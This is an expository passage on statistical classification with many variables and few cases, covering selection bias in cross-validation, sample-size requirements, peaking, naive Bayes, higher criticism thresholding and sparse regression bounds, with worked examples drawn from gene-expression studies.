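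Careful people can easily end up with the wrong procedure. *A Case Study* describes a researcher with 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 variables, who hoped for at least 80% accuracy. Two methods that select variables as they train reached just under 60% in cross-validation. Choosing the variables beforehand, using all the samples, made the classes look separable, but the same selection procedure also perfectly separates 150 samples of pure noise.

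Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured selection bias in two well-known sets of patient data. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify the samples with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan repeated one such analysis, which adds genes one at a time to a linear rule, and then moved the gene selection inside the cross-validation.

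| Data | Cases | Genes | Error with selection outside | Error with selection inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, tumour or normal | 62 | 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia, two types | 72 | 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |

The bias is much smaller here than in the simulation because some of these genes do carry information. A reader could not have learned that from the biased estimate alone, because pure noise produced an estimated error of 3%, lower than the 6.5% for the colon data.

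Ambroise and McLachlan also repeatedly split the colon data into halves, chose genes and trained a support vector machine on one half, and tested it on the other. Over 50 splits, the lowest average test error for any number of genes was 17.5%. Six of the tissue samples may be mislabeled, which could account for part of that error. Without those samples the bias almost disappeared, though they point out that removing the difficult cases makes any rule look good.

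Four years after their warning, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* called the bias well known but still listed a fairly large number of publications that had it. Kuncheva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the correct procedure was still not widely used, probably because it takes more computing.

### How precise a small test is

A test on cases that had no influence on the rule is free of this bias, but it can still be imprecise. If a rule's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on m independent test cases has a standard error of

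√( a(1 − a) / m )

For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 7.3 percentage points with 30 test cases and 4 points with 100. The table shows the true accuracies compatible with a measured 80%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

| Test cases | Correct | Range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
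| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

A rule can score perfectly on a small sample and still make errors on new cases. If its error rate is 10%, it has about a 4% chance of getting 30 cases in a row right.

Setting aside 30 of a hospital's 60 patients for testing would halve its training data, so the hospital would use cross-validation instead. Cross-validation tests every patient once, but the row for 60 cases is only a rough guide to its precision, because the rules from different folds share most of their training cases and so their errors are not independent. Hanczar (2007) also found that the estimated error correlated much more weakly with the true error when the analyst had to select the variables or used them all than when the analyst knew the relevant ones beforehand.

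Comparing two rules takes more cases than one might expect. Let the rules have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and let d be the share of cases that both get right. Kuncheva and colleagues calculate the number of cases needed to tell them apart as

n = 3.84 · (a₁ + a₂ − 2d) / (a₁ − a₂)²

For accuracies of 85% and 80% and independent errors, the formula gives 446 cases. If the better rule is right wherever the worse one is, it gives 77. Both figures are too low, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the threshold for significance, so a study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 900 cases in the first example. An analyst choosing among thousands of genes makes many such comparisons at once.

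Searching through many models on a small sample makes the luckiest one look like the best. Kuncheva and colleagues took 20 sonar recordings, 10 from each of two classes, and kept 188 others for testing. They ranked the 60 variables, then tried all 1,023 combinations of the top ten in a linear classifier. The combination with the lowest training error got 0% of the 20 recordings wrong and 40% of the 188. Choosing by leave-one-out error was hardly better, since the chosen combination had an estimated error of 5% and a true error of 39%. One of the combinations had a true error of 28%, but none of the estimates identified it.

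The same happens when an analyst tries many classifiers and reports the best. *On the Chance Accuracies of Large Collections of Classifiers* calculates how high the best accuracy will be if every classifier guesses at random. For 100 classifiers and 60 cases, it is about 66%. An analyst can measure the effect on real data by shuffling the labels to destroy any true relationship, then running the whole search again. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes doing this 20 times with ten classifiers and recording the lowest error each time.

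Kuncheva and colleagues tried 217 combinations of classifier, ranking method and selection method on 20 data sets, most of them with thousands of variables, again using only 10 cases per class for selection and training. The two best combinations were both linear classifiers that used every variable. They conclude that with so few cases it may be better to keep all the variables. But nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with the top 20 variables than with all of them, as one would expect if irrelevant variables dominate the distances between cases.

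Rules that predict probabilities need even larger test sets, especially when the outcome is rare. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, consider a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients. They calculate that testing the model precisely requires at least 9,835 patients, of whom 177 would have a failure. So many are needed mainly to check whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too close to the average.

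### How many cases per candidate variable

Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb that a training sample should contain at least ten events for each variable. An event is a case with the less common of the two outcomes. The hospital has 30 patients with each tumour type, so under this rule it could use at most three genes. Variables the analyst considered and then discarded should count too, because they also had a chance to fit the noise.

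The rule has several weaknesses. It counts each variable once, but some variables need more than one weight. Blood type, with four categories, needs three. The rule also ignores how well the variables predict the outcome, although a strong signal is easier to distinguish from noise. Finally, the number of patients it requires depends heavily on how common the outcome is. For 20 variables it requires 200 events, which means 400 patients if half of them have the outcome and 2,000 if one in ten does.

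The statistician Richard Riley and co-workers proposed a replacement in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. Their main criterion limits overfitting through a shrinkage factor S, the number by which the analyst should multiply the fitted weights to get the best predictions for new patients. With S = 0.9, the weights are about 10% too large. A standard estimate of the factor is

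S = 1 + p / (n · ln(1 − R²_train))

where R²_train measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains in the training cases. The logarithm is negative, so S is below 1. Overfitting inflates R²_train, and the value to expect in new patients is about R² = S · R²_train. Substituting R²/S for R²_train and solving for n gives Riley's criterion:

n = p / ( (S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S) )

For 20 candidate variables, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the denominator is (−0.1) · ln(0.889) = 0.0118, so the criterion requires about 1,700 patients. With R² = 0.5, it requires about 250. For a yes/no outcome, R² here is the Cox–Snell version, which can't exceed 0.75 even when the two outcomes are equally common.

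The model's explained variation, on a scale that runs up to 1, should also drop by no more than 0.05 after correction for overfitting, and the sample should be large enough to estimate the average risk precisely. Estimating that risk to within five percentage points takes about 385 patients if half have the outcome, so the hospital would have too few patients even for this estimate, which uses no gene data. The *pmsampsize* software by Ensor calculates the minimum sample size from these criteria, which Riley and co-workers published in 2018.

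Riley's formula is hard to use mainly because the analyst has to guess R² before collecting the data. A guess based on an earlier study with selection bias would be too high, and the formula would then give too small a sample size.

The formula also assumes a regression that estimates a separate weight for every candidate, with no preference for simpler rules. For the 7,129 genes in the leukaemia data, such a regression would need about 88,000 patients, even with R² = 0.5. Ambroise and McLachlan had 72 patients and got an error of about 5% with the selection inside the cross-validation. With so few patients, the true error could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, but always predicting the more common type would be wrong 35% of the time. The genes therefore do predict the type, and this must be due to some structure in the genes or in their relationship to the disease that the formula leaves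 out.

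## How estimation errors add up across variables in a classifier

Data from 72 patients can be enough to predict the type of leukaemia from 7,129 genes. We can help explain how this is possible with a classifier simple enough for us to calculate its test error.

### The test error with estimated means

Suppose two tumour types are equally common, and the readings of p genes average +m in one type and −m in the other, where m is a list of p numbers, m₁ to m_p. Each gene varies independently around these averages, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A gene with m_j = 0 is irrelevant.

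If the hospital knew m, the best rule would multiply each reading x_j by m_j, add up the results and classify by the sign of the total. The total averages +|m|² or −|m|², where |m|² = m₁² + … + m_p², and its standard deviation is |m|. The error rate is therefore Φ(−|m|), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If |m| = 2, the error rate is 2.3%.

In practice the hospital has to estimate m from n cases. It codes the tumour type as y = +1 or −1 and takes the average of y·x_j over the cases as its estimate of m_j. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.13 for 60 patients. These errors affect the rule in two ways:

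- The average total for a new patient stays close to |m|², because the errors are as often too high as too low and mostly cancel.
- The variance of the total rises from |m|² to about |m|² + p/n, because it depends on the squares of the estimates. Squared errors cannot cancel, and each gene adds 1/n.

Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

test error ≈ Φ( −|m|² / √(|m|² + p/n) )

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a more general formula, which reduces to this one when the classes are the same size.

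The error depends on the number of genes, p, and the number of patients, n, only through the ratio p/n. If p/n is small compared with |m|², the error is almost as low as it would be if the means were known. If p/n is much larger than |m|², the error is about Φ(−|m|²·√(n/p)), which is close to 50% unless |m|² is at least comparable to √(p/n).

With 10,000 genes and 60 patients, p/n is 167, and |m|² must be about 17.4 to get the error down to 10%. If the hospital knew the true means, it would misclassify only one patient in 65,000. But it has to estimate them, and the estimated list of means equals the true list, of length |m| = 4.2, plus a random list of length √167, or about 13. The estimate therefore points 72 degrees away from the true direction.

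Classifying patients by projecting their data onto a random direction is about as accurate as guessing. Fan and Fan tried this on simulated patients with 4,500 variables each, and the error averaged 49.9% over 100 random directions.

A large number of variables is not harmful in itself. Suppose every gene has a mean of ±0.1, so that predicting the type from any one gene is wrong 46% of the time. Then |m|² = 0.01p, which grows as fast as p/n. With 60 patients, the error falls from 27% with 100 genes to 2.6% with 1,000. This relationship is as dense as possible, but it is easy to learn because many independent weak signals add up faster than the errors in estimating them.

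### Trunk's example and peaking

The result is different when later variables are weaker than earlier ones. In 1979 G. V. Trunk published an example in which variable i has a mean of ±1/√i, so each variable carries some information, but less than the one before. The sum |m|² = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p grows without limit, so the error would approach zero if the means were known. The error formula gives the following values.

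| Variables (p) | Means known | Estimated from 10 cases | Estimated from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 38% | 18% |

With 10 cases, the error is lowest near 20 variables, and with 100 cases, it is lowest near 155. Adding more variables than this makes the classifier worse, even though every variable is relevant. Researchers in pattern recognition call this peaking, because accuracy rises to a peak and then declines.

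According to the formula, one more variable lowers the error only if

m_j² > 1 / (n + 2p/|m|²)

When p/n is small, adding a variable helps only if its squared mean exceeds about 1/n, the variance of the estimated mean. When p/n is large, its squared mean has to exceed about half the average squared mean of the variables already in the rule. Trunk's later variables fall below this threshold because their squared means are much smaller than the average of those before them.

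Peaking in this example therefore depends on adding the variables in order from best to worst. 37steps' *Trunk's example* repeats the simulation with the first 1,000 variables in random order. A randomly chosen variable is about as strong as the average of the others, so on average the error keeps falling, without peaking, to the same final value as before. Peaking also disappears if the analyst gives the later variables very small weights, and nearly disappears if the analyst ranks the variables by how well they separate the training cases. 37steps argues that anyone who knew the true ranking would use it, and concludes that peaking may be much weaker in practice than in Trunk's example.

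The best-known general account of peaking is Hughes (1968), *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*. Hughes divided the possible measurements into cells and estimated each cell's probability in each class from its frequency in the training cases. Hughes then averaged the accuracy over all possible sets of cell probabilities, treating them as equally likely. For a fixed number of training cases, this average first rose with the number of cells and then fell.

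37steps' *Hughes phenomenon* describes two flaws in Hughes's analysis that others found later. Observed frequencies are the wrong estimates to use if all sets of probabilities are equally likely, and using them makes his curves wiggle after the peak. The more serious flaw, which Van Campenhout identified in 1978, is that adding cells changes the underlying problem. If all sets of cell probabilities are equally likely, then with one yes/no measurement, which has two cells, the probability of "yes" lies between 1/4 and 3/4 half the time. With a second yes/no measurement, which makes four cells, the probability of "yes" on the first lies in that range 69% of the time. Adding the second measurement has changed the assumptions about the first, so Hughes's curves do not show what happens when an analyst measures more about the same cases.

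Peaking in real data also needs to be checked on independent test cases, because the peak may often be an artefact of not using them, according to Reunanen's *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*.

### Ignoring correlations

The examples so far have used genes with independent noise and a classifier designed for independent noise, but real genes are correlated. Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical method for correlated variables, multiplies the estimated difference between the class means by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, which lists how each pair of variables varies together. With 10,000 genes and 60 patients, the method has to estimate almost 50 million different covariances from only 600,000 readings. When there are more variables than cases, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so analysts have to use a substitute called a generalised inverse.

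The alternative is to treat the variables as independent within each class, which is called naive Bayes or the independence rule. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) showed that, for normally distributed variables, naive Bayes has a much lower error than Fisher's rule in a wide range of settings when p grows faster than n. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) summarises their result as showing that the error of Fisher's rule tends to 50% as p/n grows without limit.

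Fisher's rule can also do badly at moderate p. In the simulation by 37steps, with 25 cases per class, its error peaks sharply at 50 variables, the total number of cases. The least-squares example with 40 cases had the same problem as p approached n. The simplest form of naive Bayes, which assigns each case to the nearer class mean, beat both Fisher's rule and a linear support vector machine for every number of variables. But Trunk's variables are independent, so modelling correlations could not help.

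Ignoring correlations between variables can greatly increase a classifier's error. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives a case in which naive Bayes has an error of 30.9% and Fisher's rule 6.7%, both with known means and covariances. Two genes are enough to produce these figures if the first has a mean of ±0.5, depending on the class, the second has a mean of zero in both classes, and their noise has a correlation of 0.94. Naive Bayes gives the second gene no weight, just as a test of each gene separately would discard it, and the error is Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%. Fisher's rule uses the second gene to subtract most of the noise from the first, which shrinks the noise to a third of its size and reduces the error to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%.

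If both genes had the same mean, naive Bayes would be as accurate as the best rule, because both would weight the genes equally. More generally, for standardised variables, naive Bayes matches Fisher's rule only when the list of mean differences is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, so that multiplying it by the matrix can change its length but not its direction.

### Discarding the weak variables

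Naive Bayes avoids estimating the covariances, but it still has to estimate p means. Fan and Fan showed that with many irrelevant variables, errors in these estimates alone can push the misclassification rate towards 50%, even when the classes are perfectly separable, an effect they call noise accumulation. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), the signal stops growing once the rule includes all s relevant variables, but the penalty for using all p variables grows as √p.

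Their remedy is to rank the variables by the t-statistic, which is the difference between the two class averages divided by its standard error, and apply naive Bayes to the top k only. To choose k they estimate the signal and noise in the error formula. If the classes are equally large and the variables independent, k is the number that maximises

(T₁² + … + T_k²)² / (k + T₁² + … + T_k²)

where T₁ is the largest t-statistic, T₂ the next largest, and so on. For correlated variables they also divide by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the selected variables, which usually makes k smaller.

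One simulation study used 60 cases with 4,500 variables, of which about 90 were relevant and many of those weak. The test error was 25.2% with all the variables. Keeping the best number of top-ranked variables reduced it to 1.3% when they were ranked by t-statistic and 0.2% when they were ranked by true strength. The study's method for choosing how many variables to keep selected about 30 on average and had an error of 1.5%, so selection from the data gave most of the possible benefit.

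Fan and Fan also tested their method on three sets of patient data, selecting genes using only the training cases. They compared it with nearest shrunken centroids, an earlier method that shrinks the class averages towards each other and drops genes whose averages no longer differ.

| Data | Training cases | Genes | Genes kept | Test errors | Test errors of shrunken centroids | Errors if always predicting the commoner class |
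|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 38 | 7,129 | 11 | 1 of 34 | 3 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| Lung cancer | 32 | 12,533 | 31 | 7 of 149 | 11 of 149 | 15 of 149 |
| Prostate cancer | 102 | about 12,600 | 2 | 9 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 9 of 34 |

The leukaemia result is strong. In the prostate data, both methods made as many errors as a rule that calls every sample a tumour, so this result is no evidence that either had learned anything useful for classifying new samples. The prostate test samples came from a different experiment, which may partly explain the errors. Fan and Fan also split each data set at random 100 times. On the leukaemia and lung data, naive Bayes did much worse with all the genes than with selected genes.

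### How rare and how weak the relevant variables can be

Selection can only help if the relevant variables stand out enough from the irrelevant ones. The rare-and-weak model describes how much is enough. Of p independent variables, a fraction p^(−ϑ) are relevant, so s = p^(1−ϑ). Each relevant variable has the same mean μ, and there are n = p^θ cases. The z-score of a variable is its estimated mean times √n. For an irrelevant variable, the z-score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a relevant one, it varies in the same way around

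τ = μ√n = √(2r log p)

The number r measures the strength of the relevant variables. The largest z-score among p irrelevant variables is about √(2 log p), for the same reason that the largest correlation arising by chance grows with the logarithm of p. So if r is below 1, a typical relevant variable has a lower z-score than the largest among the irrelevant ones.

Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, describe a sharp boundary for this model. As p grows with the exponents fixed, classification can succeed with an error that tends to zero if

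r > (1−θ) · ρ*(x), where x = ϑ/(1−θ)

If r is below this boundary, the error of every trained classifier tends to 50%. The function ρ* has three pieces, and the last column of the table gives the range of x as numbers of relevant variables for one example.

| x | ρ*(x) | Relevant variables, if p = 10,000 and n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | 0 | 632 or more |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | x − 1/2 | 159 to 632 |
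| 3/4 to 1 | (1 − √(1−x))² | 40 to 159 |

Suppose the classifier keeps all variables whose z-scores exceed √(2q log p) in size. Then about F = p^(1−q) irrelevant variables pass and, if q is at least r, about T = p^(1−ϑ−(√q−√r)²) relevant ones do too. If all the selected variables have equal weight, their sum for a new case has signal μT and noise √(T+F). Ignoring logarithmic factors, μ is 1/√n, so the signal is much larger than the noise if T is much larger than n and T² is much larger than nF.

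If s is greater than √(np), the analyst can keep every variable and satisfy both conditions. With fewer relevant variables, the analyst has to raise the threshold to reduce F. The ratio T²/F is greatest at q = 4r, and requiring it to exceed n there gives the second piece. For the third piece, T would fall below n before q reached 4r. The best choice is then q = 1 − θ, where about n irrelevant variables pass the threshold.

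If there are fewer relevant variables than cases, x is above 1. Each relevant variable then has to be stronger than the model allows, but strong variables are easy to find one at a time.

A study with 40 patients and 10,000 genes, 100 of them relevant, has ϑ = 0.5, θ = 0.40 and x = 0.83. The third piece gives ρ* = 0.35, and multiplying by 1 − θ puts the boundary at r = 0.21. There, τ = 1.97 and μ = 0.31, so the class means of each relevant gene have to be at about ±0.31 standard deviations.

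The boundary is asymptotic, so with 10,000 genes nothing changes suddenly at ±0.31. The next table applies the reasoning behind the error formula to this example, using the estimated means as weights for the genes that pass. It also shows a second case with stronger relevant genes. Gene counts and errors are approximate averages.

| Keep genes with z-score above | Irrelevant genes kept | Relevant kept, means ±0.31 | Test error, means ±0.31 | Relevant kept, means ±0.5 | Test error, means ±0.5 |
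|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all genes) | 9,900 | 100 | 27% | 100 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 450 | 49 | 22% | 88 | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 123 | 30 | 21% | 75 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 27 | 15 | 22% | 56 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 34% | 20 | 1.4% |

At the boundary, selecting genes reduces the error only from 27% to 21%, though a hospital that knew the means would have an error of 0.09%. With means of ±0.5, selection reduces the error almost a hundredfold. With means of ±0.2, the error is about 40% with all genes, and no selection threshold does noticeably better. Selection from so few cases can be pointless even when most variables are irrelevant, which may be one reason why linear classifiers with all the variables did best in the experiments by Kuncheva and colleagues with 10 cases per class.

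### Higher criticism thresholding

The best threshold depends on how many relevant variables there are and how strong they are, and an analyst knows neither. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, proposed a way to choose the threshold from the z-scores alone:

1. Compute the z-score of each variable from the training cases.
2. Convert it to a P-value, the probability that an irrelevant variable would have a z-score at least as large in size.
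3. Sort the P-values from smallest to largest and call the i-th one π_(i).
4. For each i up to a tenth of p, calculate the score

HC(i) = √p · (i/p − π_(i)) / √( (i/p)(1 − i/p) )

5. Find the i with the highest score and keep the i variables with the smallest P-values.

The share of variables with P-values up to π_(i) is i/p. If all variables were irrelevant, the expected share would be π_(i). The score measures how far the observed share exceeds the expected one, in units of the standard deviation of that difference, so the procedure puts the threshold where the data differ most clearly from pure noise.

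In the example with means of ±0.31, about 499 genes have z-scores above 2 in absolute value, compared with 455 expected by chance. The score at this threshold is 2.0. It rises to 2.4 at a threshold of 2.75 and falls to 1.3 at 4. The procedure would therefore use the 2.75 threshold and keep about 81 genes, for a test error of about 21%, as low as with the best threshold. The result will vary from sample to sample because each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.

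Donoho and Jin proved that the idealised version of this threshold, which uses expected instead of observed P-values, succeeds wherever the best possible threshold does. Their analysis assumes that n grows only as a power of log p, which corresponds to θ = 0. Jin and Ke report the matching result for n = p^θ. Their result also covers correlated variables if each variable is directly linked to only a few others and the analyst knows these links.

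### Why a good selection can be mostly irrelevant variables

About 59 of the 81 genes in this example are irrelevant, and many analysts would consider such a selection a failure. Analysts often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected, at a level such as 5%. In the table, with means of ±0.31, the relevant genes kept outnumber the irrelevant ones only at a threshold of 4, where the error is 34%. Donoho and Jin showed that controlling the false discovery rate succeeds in a substantially smaller part of the rare-and-weak model than higher criticism does.

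They also calculated the share of the selected variables that are irrelevant at the best threshold, again for θ = 0. If r is above ϑ, this share tends to zero. If r is between ϑ/3 and ϑ, it tends to (ϑ − r)/(2r), which is one half for ϑ = 0.6 and r = 0.3. If r is below ϑ/3 but still above the boundary, the share tends to 100%, yet the classifier's error tends to zero. The best threshold in this range is 2τ, twice the typical z-score of a relevant variable. A relevant variable passes it only if chance variation in the training cases roughly doubles its z-score, so it performs about half as well on new cases.

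The reason is that signals add up in proportion to their number, while independent noise adds up only as a square root. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, give a simple version with yes/no variables that vote on the class. Each relevant variable is right with probability 1/2 + γ, and each irrelevant one with probability 1/2. If k of the v voters are relevant and all are independent within each class, the vote is wrong with a probability of at most

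exp(−2γ²k²/v)

With γ = 0.1, a vote by 100 relevant variables has an error rate of at most 14%. A vote by 500 relevant and 1,500 irrelevant variables has an error rate of at most 8%, even though three-quarters of the variables predict no better than chance.

Helmbold and Long also simulated 100 training cases with 100,000 variables, of which 1,000 were relevant with γ = 0.1. After reversing the variables that tended to be wrong, they kept those that matched the class in more than a certain share of the training cases. In all three runs, the most accurate classifier consisted overwhelmingly of irrelevant variables and was right more than 90% of the time. Classifiers in which less than a quarter of the variables were irrelevant did far worse.

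Binomial probabilities explain this result. Requiring at least 70 matches out of 100 keeps about 25 relevant and 8 irrelevant variables, and the error is about 19%. Requiring at least 65 keeps about 180 relevant and 350 irrelevant variables, and the error falls to about 6%. Requiring at least 60 keeps about 5,600 irrelevant variables, and the error rises to about 8%.

Helmbold and Long proved that selecting variables too strictly can keep a classifier's error from falling to zero. They considered sequences of problems in which the relevant variables become weaker and rarer, but the error of an inclusive vote still falls to zero. In such problems, any algorithm has an error of at least λ/4 if, on average, at least a fraction λ of the variables it selects are relevant. If s is much larger than √p/γ, a vote by all p variables needs only about 1/γ² cases to succeed. With n = 1/γ², this threshold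 for s equals √(np), where selection became unnecessary in the rare-and-weak model. About 1/γ² cases are too few to tell reliably which class a relevant variable favours, let alone whether it is relevant.

These results depend on the variables not being too redundant. Helmbold and Long note that a group of identical irrelevant variables, about as large as the number of relevant ones, would outweigh the relevant ones in the vote because the group's errors would not average out. If each variable depends on at most r₀ others, the exponent in their bound is divided by r₀ + 1. The bound would therefore be nearly useless for genes that rise and fall together in groups of hundreds.

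### More than two classes

In *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features*, Moryoussef and Kipnis (2026) extended the rare-and-weak model to C classes. A variable can then be relevant without clearly separating any pair of classes, so they test whether its average differs among the classes. The usual test is the F-test from analysis of variance, which compares the variation between class averages with the variation within classes. The Kruskal–Wallis test is an alternative that uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values. Higher criticism then chooses the threshold from the P-values as before.

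If the number of classes C stays fixed as p grows, the boundary is the same as for two classes. If C grows as 2κ log p for some constant κ, the boundary is higher and rises with κ, approaching √(2κρ*) when κ is large. This is because the F-test adds up C − 1 independent components of noise, which makes a signal of the same total strength harder to detect. Below this higher boundary, the accuracy of every classifier tends to 1/C, the same as random guessing. Above it, the accuracy of higher criticism followed by a comparison with the class averages tends to 100%. The proof that this method succeeds requires n to grow more slowly than any power of p, and Moryoussef and Kipnis leave faster growth for future work. In simulations with 2,000 variables, the errors followed the higher boundary better than the two-class boundary, even with few classes.

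They also tried the method on five biological data sets, with a support vector machine and with logistic regression. The table shows the cross-validated accuracy with all variables and with the selected ones.

| Data | Cases | Variables | Classes | Support vector machine, all → selected | Logistic regression, all → selected | Variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hearts, time of day | 130 | 46,120 | 8 | 15% → 75% | 32% → 76% | 460 |
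| Worms, bacterial diet | 72 | 672 | 4 | 24% → 53% | 72% → 81% | 56 |
| Human blood, diet and study phase | 70 | 736 | 4 | 48% → 79% | 61% → 83% | 108 |
| Zebrafish livers, chemical exposure | 62 | 117 | 4 | 65% → 73% | 60% → 74% | 38 |
| Bile duct tissue, three types | 36 | 803 | 3 | 72% → 90% | 83% → 97% | 62 |

Moryoussef and Kipnis selected the variables inside each fold of the cross-validation and kept samples from the same patient or animal in the same fold, which avoids the leakage that inflated earlier gene studies. But for each data set they used whichever of the F-test and the Kruskal–Wallis test gave the higher accuracy, so the accuracies after selection are somewhat optimistic. The standard errors are mostly between 4 and 8 percentage points, so the improvement for the worms with logistic regression is uncertain. Neither problem could explain the gain for the mouse hearts, which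 was at least 44 points with both classifiers. On the real data they compared selection only with using every variable, so the results don't show whether higher criticism selects variables better than other methods do.

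## When only a few variables matter

Fan and Fan kept only 11 of 7,129 genes and still classified 33 of 34 new leukaemia samples correctly. If so few variables can be enough, the number of cases needed may depend much less on p than the earlier calculations suggest. Suppose the outcome is a number and

y = w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p + noise

where only s of the p weights differ from zero and the noise has variance σ². An analyst who knew which s variables these were would have to estimate only s weights, with an estimation error of about σ²s/n. Without that knowledge, the analyst also has to find the variables.

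### Counting the possible sets

There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 variables out of 10,000, so it takes about 111 bits to specify one choice. The natural logarithm of the number of choices is about 77, which can be approximated by s log(p/s) = 10 · log(1,000) ≈ 69. The best methods have an estimation error on the order of s log(p/s) · σ²/n.

| What the analyst knows | Estimation error, for p = 10,000 and s = 10 |
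|---|---|
| Which 10 variables are relevant | 10σ²/n |
| That only 10 are relevant, but not which | of order 69σ²/n |
| Nothing, so every weight must be estimated | about 10,000σ²/n |

Least squares can reach the figure in the last row only when there are many more cases than variables. With a million candidate variables, that figure would be a hundred times larger, but the figure of 69 would rise only to 115.

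The logarithm appears because the more wrong sets of variables there are, the better the best of them fits by chance. Suppose that none of the 10,000 variables is relevant, that they vary independently, and that there are many cases. Ten variables chosen in advance reduce the sum of squared errors on the training cases by 10σ² on average, just by fitting noise. The ten that fit best reduce it by about 127σ², because each of them has a z-score above about 3.3 in absolute value. In general, the squared z-score needed to be among the top s of p irrelevant variables grows roughly as 2 log(p/s), so the top s together reduce the sum of squared errors by an amount of order σ²s log(p/s).

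Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓ_q-balls*, proved that σ²s log(p/s)/n is the minimax rate. Their error measure concerns new outcomes for cases with the same variable values as the training cases. If an analyst tries every set of s variables and keeps the one with the best least-squares fit, this error is, with high probability, at most

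81σ² · s log(p/s)/n

however strongly the variables are correlated. No method can guarantee a better rate, provided that small groups of variables do not nearly cancel each other out. The constant 81 is very cautious. With s = 10 and p = 10,000, the bound only drops below σ² with about 5,600 cases, and simply repeating the training outcomes already has an error of σ².

Foster and George proved a result in 1994 with tighter constants for large n and p. As Tibshirani and Wasserman explain in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, searching over all sets of variables, with a suitable penalty for each variable used, gives at most 4 log p + 2 times the error of an analyst who knows the relevant variables. No method can guarantee much less than 2 log p times that error. For 10,000 variables, these factors are about 39 and 18, so the 69 in the table is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

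The other weights don't have to be exactly zero. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) points out that it is often enough if a few variables have substantial weights and the rest have very small ones. For this case, Raskutti and colleagues give a minimax rate of R√(log p/n) when the sizes of all the weights add up to at most R and σ = 1. This is the same rate as if the analyst estimated only the R√(n/log p) largest weights. Halving the error then takes four times as many cases, compared with twice as many when the other weights are exactly zero.

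### Where even sparse problems become hopeless

Verzelen (2010), in *Minimax risks for sparse regressions*, studied what happens when s log(p/s) is no longer small compared with n. For independent, normally distributed variables, the worst-case error on new cases is of order

σ² · (s/n) log(p/s) · exp[ C · (s/n) log(p/s) ]

where C is a constant. With enough cases the exponential factor is close to one. With too few, it takes over and the error explodes. From simulations and earlier theory, Verzelen derived the rule of thumb that a problem becomes extremely difficult once s log(p/s) reaches half of n. The table shows how many cases this rule requires as a minimum.

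| Relevant variables (s) | p = 1,000 | p = 10,000 | p = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 35 | 49 | 76 |
| 5 | 53 | 76 | 122 |
| 10 | 92 | 138 | 230 |
| 20 | 156 | 249 | 433 |

A hospital with 60 patients and 10,000 genes could therefore handle at most three relevant genes.

One of Verzelen's simulations had 50 cases and 5,000 variables, and each relevant variable had a weight of 1.65 times the standard deviation of the noise. Two standard methods each cut the list to 50 candidates. They kept all the relevant variables when there were few of them, but the share they kept fell clearly once there were more than four, and with eight they lost about half. When there were fewer than five relevant variables, one of the methods needed weights of roughly 0.6 noise standard deviations to keep 90% of them. The weights it needed rose steeply at five relevant variables, and with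 six, even 41 standard deviations were not enough.

In a simulation by Helmbold and Long, classifiers were right more than 90% of the time with 1,000 relevant variables and only 100 cases. This is consistent with these limits because each relevant variable was a separate noisy reading of the same class, so a classifier could miss most of them and still do well. In Verzelen's model, each relevant variable contributes its own part of the outcome. Until the analyst finds a variable, its part remains unpredicted and acts as extra noise that makes the others harder to find.

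### The lasso

A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 9 × 10¹⁶ years to try every set of 10 variables out of 10,000. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, avoids this search. It chooses the weights that minimise

½ · (sum of squared errors on the training cases) + λ · (|w₁| + … + |w_p|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the sum of the squared weights instead. Best subset selection penalises the number of non-zero weights, and this is the version that requires the impossible search.

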